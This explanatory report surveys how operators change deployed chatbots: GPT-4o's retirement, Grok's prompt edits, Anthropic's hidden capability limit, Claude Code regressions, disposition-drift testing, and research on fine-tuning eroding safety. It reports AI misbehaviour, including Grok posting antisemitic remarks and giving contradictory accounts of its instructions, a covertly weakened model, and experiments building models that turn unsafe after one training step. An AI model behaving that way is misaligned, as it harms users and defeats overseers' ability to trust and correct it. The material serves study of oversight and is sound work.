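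Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it, because ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Turley confirmed this in September 2025. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models were warmer and had more personality settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand if it counts all users, because people on the free service could not choose the model.

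On one reading, OpenAI was correcting a harmful product. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported that by June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated proceeding in California. One suit concerns Austin Gordon. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes his case in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*. Gordon stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 arrived, returned with relief when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and later died by suicide. His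 family alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicide.

On the other reading, OpenAI took away something that people relied on. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Others had built their work around the model's behavior. Some users tried to build replacements before OpenAI retired the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

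Neither the lawsuits nor the posts show how often GPT-4o harmed or helped people. A victims' group has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would feature in many such cases even if it were no worse than other models. The direct comparisons with GPT-5 are better evidence, and they support replacing GPT-4o. Approval ratings could not have settled whether to do so, since Gordon and Estrella both valued the model's warmth.

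The objectors have a stronger case about how OpenAI made the change. The company removed the model suddenly, brought it back, sometimes replaced it mid-conversation, and then retired it with two weeks' notice. Developers could still use older versions through OpenAI's API. But on 17 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and Wu found that the newest remaining fixed copy dated from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025.

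## Grok in 2025: who may change the instructions

The fastest way to change a chatbot for all its users is to edit its system prompt, as OpenAI did the night before it began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. It takes very few people to make such an edit, and in 2025 this caused trouble at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own website and replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags it in a post.

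### How one edit reaches every conversation

A language model chooses each word by calculating probabilities from all the text before it, including the system prompt. If the operator changes the stored prompt, every later reply starts from different text, even though the model's weights are the same.

The system prompt is a convenient place for small corrections. The training data of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, ended before US government export controls forced two other Claude models offline in June 2026. Anthropic therefore added a short account of the events to the prompt. It also instructed Claude to confirm the events if asked and to give a fair account instead of an opinion. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows system prompts closely, quotes Anthropic's account of the events in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*.

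Editing the system prompt can also change a chatbot's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts from different dates. One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it said the left had been more violent.

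### Three incidents

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, a user posted screenshots of Grok's instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that one line told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. He took this as a sign that keeping the prompts open was working.

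At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said the edit was unauthorised, broke its policies and bypassed its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok's own explanations were unreliable, since it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim but told several other users that it was following instructions.

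xAI promised three remedies on 16 May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The worst incident came seven weeks later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to software upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to its prompt. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, sometimes without provocation. xAI switched the bot off on X the next afternoon, after 16 hours, and later apologised.

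xAI's staff ran ablations to find the cause, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three instructions they blamed. These told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

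The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected to this explanation, arguing that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. He and xAI may both be right. A prompt acts on tendencies the model learned in training, so the old instructions could have triggered behaviour that better safety training would have prevented.

### What went wrong each time

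By xAI's account, the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February did so without asking anyone. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would have addressed that. In May, someone bypassed the existing review process, so the review rule needed technical enforcement. For example, xAI could configure its servers to load only prompts with a reviewer's digital signature.

Neither measure would necessarily have helped in July, when xAI blamed a software update rather than a rogue employee. Old instructions returned because of a release error, but the instruction to match the tone of a post worked as written, and Grok matched hateful threads as well as friendly ones. Each offensive reply then became part of the thread that Grok read before its next reply. xAI acknowledged that the instructions reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out.

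Adapting to context is often good, and it is one reason to hope that a single central model can suit many different people. In this case, the operator had set no limit on what the bot could adapt to, so one central edit caused many failures, which varied with the people in each conversation.

This kind of fault is hard to catch with ordinary tests. In its full statement, reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI says that staff test Grok against the range of personas found on X. Suppose 1 thread in 100 is hateful. A test on 200 typical threads would include about two. Once users discover that the bot will join in, they start tagging it in such threads on purpose, and the share rises far above 1 in 100. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off.

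### How the remedies held up in July

Publishing the prompts did not expose the fault. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that one of the lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the published history, and that xAI was updating the repository by hand. The incomplete record also led outsiders to suspect other lines. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had openly edited the prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison first guessed that this line and another published one, about bias in the media, had caused the outburst, but a few days later xAI blamed different lines.

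Willison suggests publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. This method could still miss instructions that other software adds afterwards, as happened in July. A more reliable record would contain the complete text that the model receives, with users' words removed.

Stricter review of the prompt file also did not cover the July instructions, which arrived through a code update. xAI says it tests changes to Grok before releasing them, but it did not say whether those tests missed the old instructions or never ran on that update.

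Through monitoring, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but they didn't switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, replayed simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong, and added further monitoring and checks before release.

Developers can also change a model's answers without editing its prompt. After xAI removed the February line, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. This is only an inference, but readers can't rule it out from a published prompt.

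When users asked Grok 4, released in July 2025, for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering, though this was not in its published instructions. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and looked for its maker's. The company edited the prompt to require independent analysis and said it was also working on the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

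### When the owner orders the change

Tighter security stops unauthorised people from editing the prompt, but it doesn't prevent edits that the company's owner wants. In 2025 a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. WUSF (2025) reports that Musk disliked the answer and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's.

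The New York Times test suggests this was part of a wider pattern. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government or the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The sample is small, but the method is good because it changes the prompt and keeps the questions the same. The leftward shifts also show that even the person in charge of a prompt can't control its effects precisely.

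Whether these edits count as misalignment is debatable. Musk and his supporters thought Grok was too "woke" and saw the edits as correcting a bias. An operator is entitled to revise its specification, and no model is free of political leanings. But xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". If one person's displeasure can change an answer overnight, a user who relies on that promise has been misled, even when every edit went through the proper review.

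xAI kept changing its mind. The prompt of 11 July told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Later problems went beyond politics. Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* recalls a period when Grok praised Musk as a better role model than Jesus. From late December 2025, it produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, including minors. xAI's first response was to restrict image generation through replies on X to paying users. In March 2026 it restricted all questions to Grok in X posts to subscribers, which probably also reduced the number of people likely to notice a bad change.

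By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI. In February 2026, two former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr. One said Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in July and gave it an F. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so the graders may have missed some of its safety work.

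### Who gets to know

Disclosure lets other people see and object to an owner's changes to a system, though it can't prevent them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight AI companies, xAI and Anthropic, published their chatbots' system prompts. By April 2026, Willison counted Anthropic as the only major developer publishing them, so xAI had either stopped publishing its prompts or no longer met his standard.

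Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic itself released a model, Claude Fable 5, with a hidden limit. When software detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document but did not notify users when it happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it secret sabotage, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

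The limit raises the same question as a prompt edit does about what an operator may do without telling users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains that the company worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Flagged requests in its apps now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the model through Anthropic's API get a reason for the refusal.

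*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's reasons for the original secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it makes fewer mistakes and can be released sooner. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that blocks a newly discovered trick, since publishing the wording might help attackers before the fix is complete. Operators also sometimes need to act before they can consult anyone.

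If a limit is secret, users can't report its mistakes because they don't know about them. Suppose the software flags 3 requests in every 10,000, and 1 of those 3 is innocent. If the software notifies that user, they can complain, and the operator learns that a third of its flags are wrong. Otherwise the user just gets a poor answer and may conclude that the model is weak or the research idea was bad. Anthropic expected few false alarms from the hidden limit, but the wrongly flagged users, who were best placed to show otherwise, would not have known they were affected.

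An operator can often keep its detection methods secret while telling users that a limit exists and when it has been applied. Anthropic's revised policy does roughly this. If even the wording of a prompt is sensitive, the operator could show it to an outside body immediately and publish it later. The EU's code of practice for AI models already asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

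Telling users when the restriction applies settles the complaint about deception but not the one about power. Jeremy Howard, who cofounded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was denying others help that it could still use itself. He wrote on X that a company worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026). Critics got Anthropic to disclose when the restriction applied, but the company kept it and still decided whom it applied to.

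## Faults in Claude's service: noticing that a system has changed

Anthropic weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers on purpose. Twice before that, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it made Claude's answers worse by accident or misjudgement, and it took weeks to find out which of its changes were responsible. It had not changed the model's weights in either case.

### Six changes

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first episode. In early August 2025, the company's software began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for conversations of up to 1 million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, staff made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. A user whose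 request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up questions, so some people were affected much more than the average user.

The second bug, a faulty setting, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer. The third was in a shortcut for compiling the list of probable tokens from which Claude picks each token at random. The shortcut sometimes left out the most probable token. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the faulty shortcut.

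The second episode involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the problems to three changes. The first lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, so Anthropic's choice of default determined the effort level for most users.

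Engineers made the second change to save money and time. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. The engineers wanted the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

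The third fault was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem with it. After users complained, staff removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. They found that this line had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

| Change | Start | End | Days |
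|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | 30–44 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most probable token dropped | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–17 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

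### Why it took weeks

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic could confirm them, but staff could not at first tell the new complaints from the usual ones. The faults also overlapped and affected different people at different times, so the reports contradicted each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change, because the change was routine.

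Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a test that scores only the final result won't detect them. Privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so engineers couldn't simply read the ones that had gone wrong. Cursor, which trains on its customers' sessions, has much more data to examine. Anthropic's rules protect users, but they make the company depend on users to send in examples.

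In 2026 many staff often used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, rather than the one customers had. An unrelated internal experiment made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and a change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which few automated tests are likely to include. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took over a week.

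After the 2025 episode, Anthropic had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in the products built around the model, so evaluations that call the model directly would not have caught them. The evaluations would have to use Claude Code itself, as a customer does.

Outsiders can collect good evidence of a decline and still misidentify the cause. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. She found that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it properly. She linked this to a February setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, but Anthropic replied that the setting changed only the display. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms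 she reported closely match the three changes Anthropic later identified as causes. However, she thought the decline began around February, before the first of those changes. Either she dated it too early or the changes don't fully explain it.

Some users also pointed to falling benchmark scores, but this evidence was weaker. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks. He saw only small differences where the sets overlapped, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

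### How many tests a small decline takes

Suppose a model completes 70% of coding tasks and a faulty version completes 67%. The number of independent tasks on which an operator must test each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750. With 500 tasks per version, the chance of detecting the decline is only about 17%. At 50 tasks a day, collecting 3,750 results takes 75 days.

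A fault that affects few requests is far harder to detect. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate from 70% to 50%, sending 0.8% of requests to them would lower the overall rate by 0.16 points, and detecting that would take about 1.3 million tasks per version. Sending 16% to them would lower it by 3.2 points, and about 3,300 tasks per version would be enough. So Anthropic had little hope of finding the routing bug from an average score in early August. It would have needed to check directly that each request had reached the right kind of server.

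Giving both versions the same tasks helps because it removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, about 860 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point decline.

An operator can also detect changes by adding up evidence over time. The website aistupidlevel.info (2026) tests models daily and adds up their shortfalls, so a long run of slightly bad days triggers an alarm even though one very bad day may not. As of 13 November 2026, it had detected no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5.

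### An earlier dispute about ChatGPT

Even a large and certain change may not be a decline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51% on a set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. The June version classified almost every number as not prime. It had also stopped writing out its steps, although the question told it to think step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 50% to 76%.

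The study's first version used only prime numbers, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this made a change in guessing look like a loss of ability. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the divisors it should try but didn't try them. In the coding task, the June version added explanatory text around its programs. The study's researchers counted these as failures because the output would not run as it stood, but they didn't check whether the code itself was right.

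The critics and the revised study used different composite numbers, so the study's 84% does not necessarily contradict the critics. The critics left out any composite with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score 91% on the revised test, so 84% does not establish that GPT-4 could test for primes in March.

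Nobody disputed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and that alone can break a program built on the old behaviour. But Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 had become worse overall.

### Measuring a change in disposition

A model may become more willing to help with something dangerous, or less willing to accept being shut down, while its accuracy stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such tendencies a model's disposition and proposes a test for changes in it. The test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access that its task doesn't require, and 30 on accepting human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests that the model should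 refuse. A second AI model classifies the answers.

Kaplan first measured the noise floor, which is how much results differ when nothing has changed. Every version of a model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of 40 such comparisons the difference looked statistically significant, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

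The smallest change the test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as before). This was about 3 points for a model that reasons before answering and gives the desired answer about 95% of the time. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for models that answered directly, because their answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since most of the noise came from the models being tested.

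To find out whether the test detects real changes, Kaplan created some. He trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He then compared each model with a copy trained on correct answers alone. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with its reasoning switched on or off:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in self-interest score, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off |
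|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. An operator who tests a model and then lowers its reasoning effort to save time may therefore expose behaviour that the test missed. Anthropic's March 2026 change was probably a mild case, because Claude still reasoned at medium effort. In a further experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to remove about four-fifths of the behaviour change in the model trained on 75% harmful answers.

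A single overall score would not have revealed the change, even in the model trained entirely on harmful answers. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven aspects of disposition. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the fall could easily have been chance. But self-interest had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. When seven scores are weighted equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by less than 3 points.

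Testing each score separately makes a false alarm more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 30%. To guard against this, Kaplan wrote new questions on the two aspects whose scores had changed and tested again. With reasoning on, self-interest worsened again, by 12 points, but the change in acceptance of oversight was too small to rely on.

The experiment covers two small models and deliberate training, not an operator's routine updates. The questions were also easy to recognise as test questions. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but the method would fail on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The method can detect changes only in behaviour that its questions cover. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery before release because none of the tests that could block the release measured it.

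### Staged rollout and rollback

Suppose a service answers 1 million requests a day, an update ruins half of its answers, and staff need three hours to notice and respond. Users get 62,500 bad answers if everyone has the update, but 625 if only 1% have it.

The small stage is much less informative about rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, the operator needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The whole service handles 300,000 requests in about seven hours, but the 1% group takes 30 days. A larger first stage would find the rare fault sooner but expose more people to any common fault. Operators can partly avoid this tradeoff by starting very small, to rule out obvious failures, and then holding a larger stage for longer.

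Releasing updates in stages also helps to identify the cause of a fault. If a random tenth of users has a new version and complaints rise only among them, the new version is probably the cause. In August 2025, Anthropic could see that complaints had increased but could not match them to particular changes.

Anthropic already sent updates to small groups first, but that did not catch the 2025 bugs. Some would have been hard to catch this way however large the groups were. The routing bug, for example, did little harm until a separate change made it common, so a trial of either change alone could have looked fine. In April 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to have more staff use the public version.

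A rollback is quickest when the operator knows which change to undo. Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as it had traced the 3% loss to it. It was less sure about the bug that dropped tokens, which it had confirmed only in Claude Haiku 3.5. But it also undid the change for Opus 3, where users' complaints fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4, where it could not reproduce the fault. Undoing a suspect change without proof is reasonable if the old version worked and the change contains nothing that users urgently need.

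A rollback comes too late for people who already have the update, which matters most when everyone gets it at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty security configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which spared only the computers that had not yet received it. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike had long released its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it had exempted these files so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It now releases them in stages too, and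 lets customers decide when and where to install them.

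## Experiments on whether safety training survives further updates

Further training changes a released model's weights, which the faults in Claude's service did not do. Such training can weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, weakened the safety training of two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary collections of questions and helpful answers also made both models less safe, but to a smaller degree. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting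 their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might work against their tendency to refuse.

### How much models lose

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained open models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders of the tasks, then sent each model 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers.

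| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before | After three tasks (average) | Range across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

The order of the updates mattered a great deal. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when it learned the science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when it learned them last. Testing an update on the original model is therefore a poor way to predict what the same update will do after several others.

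Llama also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Its refusal rate on them fell from 72.4% before the training to 12.3% afterwards. So the training made the model more compliant in general, and users would welcome this part of the change.

Safety losses can build up over a longer series of updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The model's safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9.

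How much safety a model loses also depends on what the later training teaches. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then taught it one new skill. The model fulfilled 66.0% of harmful requests when that skill was school maths, 46.4% when it was coding, and only 6.2% when it was classifying film reviews. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that maths training weakened the safety of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

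According to earlier research that Guo and colleagues summarise, safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest follows from that. Training on thousands of maths examples that go straight to an answer could weaken this habit, even if none of them mentions anything dangerous. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless training disrupts the internal routing by which a model turns a harmful request into a refusal. If only the routing breaks, that would also explain why refusals can be recovered.

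These are small open models, and the figures come from training without any protection. A large operator can repeat its safety training before each release, so the rates don't show what happened to ChatGPT or Claude. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, notes that each round of updates risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

### Why tests before an update can't settle the matter

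In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no test of a model's inputs and outputs can establish in advance whether its good behaviour will survive an update.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an output y. One pair might be a question about making a bomb together with usable instructions. A model f has static alignment if it never produces a forbidden output:

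f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

For post-update alignment, they choose a set of training examples V and change the model's weights θ by one step of gradient descent, the standard training method:

new θ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on V)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss, a measure of error, changes with each weight, and α is the step size. The model has post-update alignment with respect to V if it still avoids every forbidden output after this step, whatever the value of α. This includes α = 0, so such a model also has static alignment. The definition is lenient because it covers only one step and real updates take many, but it is also strict because that step can be large enough to wreck an ordinary model.

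The theorem shows that static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and that no evaluation based only on inputs and outputs can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions. It holds for any non-empty O and V, given some mild technical conditions. The proof works at a fixed step size, so the result doesn't depend on allowing enormous steps.

The idea behind the proof is that different weights can compute the same function and yet respond differently to training. Take a model with two weights, whose output is w₂ × w₁ × x. In model A both weights are 1. In model B they are 10 and 0.1. Both models return x for every input, so no test can tell them apart. Now train each on a single example, in which the right answer for the input 1 is 1.1. Use a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss:

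| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Changes in the weights | +0.001 and +0.001 | +0.0001 and +0.01 |
| Output for input 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Output for input 1 after | 1.002 | 1.100 |

Each weight moves in proportion to the other, because the other weight determines how strongly the output depends on it. To first order, the change in the output is therefore proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 for model A and 100.01 for model B, so the same step changes B's output about fifty times as much.

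Model B is only more sensitive, and it still moves towards the right answer. With more weights, the same trick can do something worse. Bakman and colleagues insert a matrix and its inverse between the last two layers of a network. The two cancel out when the model computes an answer, so its behaviour is unchanged, but not in the gradient. With a suitable choice of matrix, a training step on harmless examples can move the output for a chosen forbidden input to any value. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden weights.

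An operator can still apply the update to a copy of the model and test the copy before releasing it. Outside evaluators who see only a model's answers can't do this, and neither can anyone who approves a model before its customers fine-tune it. The operator also has to repeat the tests for every update, which is demanding for a company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does.

The theorem doesn't rule out inspecting the weights either, since 10 and 0.1 are visibly different from 1 and 1. But in a real model it is hard to know what to look for. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried one candidate, a direction in a network's internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusals. In one retrained version of Mistral, this direction barely changed, with a similarity of 0.976 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet the model fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. Another version fulfilled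 only 1.0%, even though the direction had changed much more, to a similarity of 0.718.

### Building models that fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues tested whether hidden failures are possible in real language models by deliberately creating some. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights but badly after a single training step on 32 harmless examples. The examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

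They did this separately for three kinds of behaviour. The first was refusing harmful requests. The second was honesty, measured by correct answers to trivia questions. The third was privacy, measured by whether the model revealed facts about invented authors that it was supposed to have forgotten. These are the results for the altered Llama:

| Single training step on | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed (0 to 1) |
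|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| Dolly, another instruction collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| School maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The altered Mistral behaved similarly, with safe responses falling from 94.8% to 4.4% after the step on the original examples. But a step on maths problems hardly triggered the change, and a step on Dolly triggered it for only some of the behaviours. The method worked with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001, but with 0.00001 the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before the step and failed them afterwards.

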